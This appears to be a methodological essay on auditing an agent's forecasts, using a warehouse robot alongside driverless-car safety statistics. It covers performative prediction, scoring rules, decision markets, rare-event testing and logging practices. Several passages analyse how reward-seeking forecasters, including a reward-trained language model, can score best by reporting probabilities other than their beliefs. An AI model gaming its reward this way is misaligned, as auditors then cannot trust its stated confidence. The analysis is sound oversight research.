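A record of the route the robot didn't take can sometimes settle a particular case. If a camera shows that a fallen pallet blocked the right aisle for the whole hour, a right turn would have failed, provided the pallet would have fallen whichever way the robot turned. Without such a record, the auditor should ask instead how left and right turns compare on average, which can be tested by choosing turns at random. If the claim is that the robot *expected* the right turn to go worse, the auditor can check it against the saved network.

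### Fears that are never tested

The robot can correct some of its errors by acting on them. If it expects too much of the right aisle, it goes there, arrives late and can lower its estimate. But if it expects too little, it stays away and never gets the results that would show its mistake.

Suppose the true chance of arriving is 0.8 after a right turn and 0.7 after a left turn. A thousand robots learn separately, and each tries turning right twice. About 40 of them fail both times. If these robots estimate each chance from their own success rate and always choose the turn with the higher estimate, they will never turn right again once a left turn has succeeded. The problem will not be visible in their logs, because their forecasts for left turns will come to match the results.

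A million more left turns would not help, because the log would still lack overlap. The auditor needs some right turns that the robot would not have chosen. If the software picks a right turn at random on 2% of 10,000 visits, the resulting 200 turns estimate the arrival rate with a standard error of about 0.03. If the fear is justified and the true rate is 0.5 instead of 0.8, those 200 turns would cause about 40 more late arrivals than left turns would.

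That may be acceptable for late arrivals but not for collisions with people. If the robot avoids an aisle because it expects to hit someone there, the auditor can test that expectation with dummies or in a simulator. The result will depend on how closely these resemble real people, so the expectation may remain partly untested.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a supervisor sees the robot's forecast, f, and clears the aisle with probability 1 − f, so a lower forecast brings more help. The robot arrives in 40% of runs without help and 90% of runs with it. Its overall arrival rate is

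0.4f + 0.9(1 − f) = 0.9 − 0.5f

If the robot reports 0.4, its chance of arriving without help, it arrives 70% of the time and seems underconfident. If it reports 0.6, it arrives 60% of the time. Both forecasts are correct, but 0.4 is its chance of arriving without help, and 0.6 is its chance of arriving when it reports 0.6.

This is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made valid economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars replied that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes, as 0.6 does here.

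A forecast that affects its own outcome can be calibrated and still be a bad one to make. Suppose a dispatcher gives priority to robots that forecast at least a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, and a robot arrives on time in 80% of runs with priority and 20% without it. Constant forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 are then both perfectly calibrated, but a robot that always forecasts 0.2 is usually late because its forecast denies it priority. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts of this kind can always be found efficiently, and warns that they are not always desirable.

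Retraining can hide a prediction's influence on the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change its environment, and the changed environment supplies the next training data. If engineers retrain the supervised robot on each month's arrival rate, its report goes from 0.4 to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.625, and eventually settles at 0.6. The report is then well calibrated, but only while the supervisor keeps responding in the same way. On a night shift with no supervisor, the robot would arrive 40% of the time.

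Rewarding accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but in this example the robot gets its best average score by reporting 0.575, even though its chance of arriving after that report is about 0.61. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. A specially designed score can make this difference arbitrarily small if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, but no score can guarantee this with more than two outcomes.

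Collecting more of the same data would measure the 60% arrival rate more precisely, but it would not reveal the 40% arrival rate without help. The auditor can find that rate by hiding the forecast from the supervisor on a random share of visits and recording any help the supervisor gives for other reasons.

### Honest forecasts about every option

Using a forecast to choose an action also affects whether the forecast can be checked, because only the chosen action produces a result. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. Experts forecast how likely each developer is to finish on time if hired, and they earn money by improving the current forecasts. The manager then hires the developer with the higher probability.

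Suppose the current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and an expert believes they should be 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, so the improved forecast for A is never scored and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and the expert can expect a reward.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring system can give honest forecasts about every option a higher expected score than any other forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that will never be chosen, any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so no scoring system can make each prefer to report their own belief.

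If every action has some chance of being taken, we can divide each score by the probability of the action taken, as importance sampling does with returns. The forecast for a rare right turn then counts as much, on average, as it would if the robot always turned right. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that very small probabilities make the rewards for forecasting highly variable and the worst possible loss large.

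*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation. It proves that, without giving the expert a reason to recommend a worse action, a score can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and its expected value, setting aside any private evidence the decision maker has. Rewarding forecast accuracy alone can lead to bad recommendations. For example, suppose a robot's reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its forecast probability of success and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A route with a 0.6 chance of success earns at most 0.76 on average, while a route that always fails earns 1 because the robot can forecast failure with certainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving the expert a share of the decision maker's gains.

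Competition between forecasters may remove the need for random choices if the aim is only to choose well. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), if two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, their forecasts can lead the decision maker to the best action in equilibrium. But nobody observes the result of a rejected action, so an auditor still can't check the forecast for that action.

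These theorems concern forecasters that choose their statements to earn a higher reward. They matter most for a language model trained with rewards to state its chances after each turn. An ordinary value network has no such incentive, but it still lacks results from turns the robot never takes.

### Rare disasters

More data does help with rare events, but the amount needed can be enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in one mile, the equation behind the rule of three, (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the number of miles, n:

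n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance of about 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated distances for more demanding questions and more common events.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
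|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, the taxis of Waymo, which grew out of that project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, where the benchmark predicts 58). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes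 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence of fewer crashes and injuries.

The total is close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish a lower death rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Even if the cars' true death rate were 80% below the 2013 human rate, they would have only about a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

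The software also changed while the miles were accumulating. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes the same system used in the same way throughout. Waymo combines results from all its software and hardware releases, because separating them would leave too little data for each. The combined record is therefore an average over many versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. If the newest release had driven 20 million miles without a death, that record alone would rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

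Miles driven by earlier releases support a claim about the newest release only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones were on average. Waymo's evidence for this comes from its tests before each release, not from the mileage. The comparison also excludes freeways, so the total mileage can't establish how safe the cars are there.

If the warehouse robot injures people too rarely for an auditor to count injuries, the auditor can instead count warning signs that happen more often, such as emergency stops close to a person. The auditor then has to assume that fewer emergency stops mean fewer injuries.

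Reconstructing past disasters is another substitute. Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But such a test can't include a kind of crash that only the software would cause.

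### An agent or a world that has changed

A forecast the robot made in March is about the robot and warehouse as they were then. If engineers have replaced the network and moved the shelves by June, results from June describe the changed robot and warehouse, so collecting more of them would not test the March forecast.

The human safety record that driverless cars have to beat also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. A car that was safer than the average driver when testing began might not be by the time it ended.

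If engineers have kept the old network, an auditor can at least separate changes in the robot from changes in the warehouse. In June, the auditor randomly assigns the old and new versions to comparable runs. The arrival rates below are invented.

| Network | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Version 15 | Not yet built | 0.75 |

Version 12 did 0.10 worse in June than in March, so the warehouse had become harder. Under the same June conditions, version 15 did 0.05 better than version 12. An auditor who had only the March result for version 12 and the June result for version 15 would wrongly conclude that the update had made the robot worse.

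Han and colleagues used the same principle to measure improvement. They saved a version of each model after every day of training and later tested all nine versions, including the original, on the same 500 questions on the same day. The later versions' better scores therefore can't be explained by easier questions.

### What to set up before deployment

Most of these substitutes depend on records that nobody can recreate afterwards, so the robot's operators should set up the following procedure before it starts work.

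1. Log the forecast for every turn the robot could take before it moves, including the turns it rejects. Record the event, time limit, software version and time in a file that the robot can't edit.
2. Keep every version of the network. At each audited junction, save the robot's inputs, memory, settings and position in each random stream. If the robot uses a hosted model, test important claims before the provider withdraws that version.
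3. Have people decide which choices are harmless, without relying on the robot's own estimates. Choose among these at random on a small share of visits, and log the probability of each choice.
4. Hide the forecasts from staff on another random share of visits, and log every time someone helps the robot.
5. Keep a staging copy, such as a closed-off aisle or a simulated warehouse that runs the same software. Update it when the real warehouse changes, and measure how far its results differ from real ones.
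6. Decide which features two visits must share to count as near-repeats before looking at any outcomes. Then send the robot back to the junction under those conditions as often as its work allows.

The log also has to show which outcomes are missing. Over five days, Han and colleagues could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of their questions at the scheduled time, and dropped those questions. If a warehouse log lost outcomes at that rate and the robot arrived in 70% of the remaining runs, its true arrival rate could be anywhere from 45% to 81%. Leaving out the missing runs would be especially misleading if robots that get stuck also fail to report.

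If engineers update the network often, each version can make too few random choices to be informative. A robot that passes the junction 50 times a day and turns right at random on 2% of visits takes about 100 days to make 100 such turns, enough to measure an arrival rate to within about 0.10. If engineers replace the network every 30 days, each version makes only about 30 random right turns, and the margin of error grows to about 0.18. The operators could leave one robot on the old version for the full 100 days while they update the others.
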